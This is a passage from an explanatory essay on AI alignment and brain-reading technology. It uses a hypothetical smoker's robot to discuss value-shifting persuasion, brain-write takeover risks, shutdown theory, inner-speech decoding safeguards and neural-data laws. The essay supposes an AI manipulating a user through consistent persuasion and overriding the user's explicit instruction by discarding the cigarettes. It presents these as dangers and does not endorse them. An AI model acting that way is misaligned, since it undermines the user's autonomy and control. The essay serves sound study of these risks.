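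Even a weak predictor could matter if a machine used it often. Suppose the robot chooses between two messages each day, and its model identifies the more persuasive one 61% of the time, the same accuracy as the snack predictions. It would send the more persuasive message on about 223 days a year, compared with about 183 if it chose at random. Nobody knows whether predictions about messages would be as accurate as those about snacks.

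Mitelut and colleagues argue that a machine could change people's goals without deceiving or coercing them. In their simulations, truthful recommendations from an AI can drastically alter a person's values, even when the AI's influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

A weak influence can outweigh stronger ones by being consistent. Suppose other influences push the smoker one unit towards smoking or one unit towards quitting each day, at random, while the robot always pushes a tenth of a unit towards smoking. After 400 days, the robot's pushes add up to 40 units towards smoking, while the random pushes have mostly cancelled out, typically leaving a net effect of about 20 units in one direction or the other.

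Mitelut and colleagues suggest hard limits on how far an AI may influence values. This is sensible, but to enforce a limit we would need to know what the person would have wanted without the AI. Armstrong and colleagues rely on the same unobservable comparison. The simulations are also much simpler than people, who get bored with advice, argue with it and ask their friends. But Mitelut and colleagues point out that people can feel in control of choices that something else has shaped, so the smoker might not notice the AI's influence and have no reason to argue.

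### Limiting access and improving the design

Read-only access would prevent some of the worst outcomes. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav argues that an AI able to write signals into a brain could take control of a person more easily. People have long experience of others trying to manipulate them through speech, but brains have no comparable defence against hostile signals sent directly to neurons. Even with read-only access, the AI would still learn about human psychology faster. The smoker's robot would also still have a voice, a screen and the shopping list, which may be enough to influence someone it understands well.

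A different reply is that accurate data should make a machine safer, and that the design is at fault if the data makes it less safe. On this view, researchers should look for methods of learning values that come with an argument for why more evidence improves the results. Brain data would be a good test of such methods, because the machine would have to recover a recognisable person from a mass of physical detail.

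Some theory supports this. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. One is that the machine knows what the human has observed. For instance, if the smoker smells gas and shouts "stop", a robot that knows about the smell has good reason to take the order seriously. Two others are that people never request shutdown when it isn't needed, and that the machine can carry out its own decision to shut down. Access to the smoker's mind might help with the first condition, but not with these two.

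More data could also correct overconfidence. After comparing thousands of brain readings with the smoker's considered answers, the robot might learn that its readings were right only 80% of the time, and so keep asking the smoker. This works only if the designers treat those answers as the standard. If they had trained the robot to treat the answers as noise and the brain signal as the truth, the same comparisons would make it trust the smoker's answers less.

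### Decoding inner speech

The urgency of these dangers depends partly on what a machine can read. Speech implants record from the brain's motor cortex and turn a paralysed person's attempts to talk into text. Attempting to talk is tiring, so Kunz, Krasa and colleagues tested whether people could just imagine the words (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, 2025).

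Three people with severe speech impairments imagined saying sentences while a computer decoded them in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the computer got 14 to 33% of words wrong, depending on the person. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which the researchers tested on two people, it got 26 to 54% wrong. The participants preferred imagining speech to attempting it because imagining took less effort. However, a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode inner speech better than chance, so an implant might pick up words its user never meant to say aloud.

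The researchers then looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. One woman memorised three arrows before moving a joystick in the same directions. While she waited to move, the computer could partly decode the sequence from a speech area of her brain, probably because she was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". It could not decode the sequence when she memorised the movements as a line drawing. Two other participants counted coloured shapes, and the numbers the computer decoded tended to rise as they counted.

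When participants thought about prompts such as a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish, and nobody's free thinking was decoded into complete, intelligible sentences. Frank Willett, one of the researchers, said in News Ghana's *AI Systems Are Getting Closer to Decoding Human Thought* that fully unfiltered inner speech is still out of reach. A similar implant might therefore detect the smoker counting the cigarettes left in a packet, but not follow an inner argument about whether to quit.

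Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. In one, they trained a decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence. They tested it only on recordings, where it ignored inner speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before. In the other, the implant decoded inner speech only after the user silently said a keyword. In real-time tests with one participant, the system was 98.75% accurate at detecting whether she had said the keyword.

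The keyword lets a person consent each time, but if its 1.25% error rate applied to 400 separate stretches of private inner speech a day, the implant would unlock by mistake about five times. The keyword also controls only when the implant decodes, so a machine could still misuse speech the person chose to unlock.

Without an implant, decoding usually needs a lot of cooperation. Adrien Doerig and colleagues used brain scans of eight people looking at pictures to generate short captions of those pictures. In Freie Universität Berlin's *Can Large Language Models Read Our Thoughts?* (2026), Doerig explains that people can disrupt an MRI scan by moving their tongue or doing sums in their head. Discover's *We Want to Hear Your Thoughts* describes another system. After people had spent 16 hours in a scanner, it produced rough paraphrases of stories they heard, but it did not seem to transfer from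 one person to another.

The technology is improving, however. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* that a system using magnetic brain scans decoded sentences with 29% of characters wrong. The volunteers were typing sentences they had memorised, so the system was not decoding silent thought. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that an implant in a Neuralink trial has turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words, in the voice they had before their illness.

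The need for cooperation also protects people less when they have their own reasons to wear a device. A smoker who wore a headband every night to sleep better would be cooperating with the recording, whatever the company later did with it.

### Laws on neural data

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a US company that sells brain-reading headsets, to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one.

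UNESCO approved the first global ethical framework for neurotechnology in November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Neurodatos*. It is a recommendation, so governments must still pass their own laws to bind companies. HeadTopics also reports that neither the European Union nor Spain specifically classifies neural data as sensitive.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, explains that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that collect, use or share neural data in unfair or deceptive ways. But the commission has to judge these practices case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices. In much of the country, what a headset company may do with its customers' brain data therefore depends heavily on what it has told them and what the commission would consider unfair.

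California and Colorado classified neural data as sensitive in 2024, and Connecticut and Montana later followed. These laws differ in what they cover. According to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*, Colorado's act protects neural data as a kind of biological data, which it defines as data that a company uses or intends to use for identification. The act might therefore not cover brain signals that a company used only to detect cravings.

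Employers are another concern, because some devices can predict when people will be productive or need a break. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reported in August that California was moving to regulate neurotechnology. An Illinois bill would add neural data to a law that already requires written notice and informed consent and lets people sue. The bill had not become law when Mondaq's *Neural Data Is The Next Frontier In Biometric Privacy* described it.

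The Illinois bill covers only information that comes from measuring the nervous system, and excludes anything inferred from other data. If the robot worked out from purchases and conversations that the smoker was most easily persuaded just before breakfast, the bill would not apply, even if a brain scan would have revealed the same thing.

Consent also protects the smoker less against their own robot than against an employer or an advertiser. The smoker might gladly agree to the scans, hoping for help to quit. The robot could then obey every rule about collecting and sharing the data and still throw away the packet after the smoker had told it not to.
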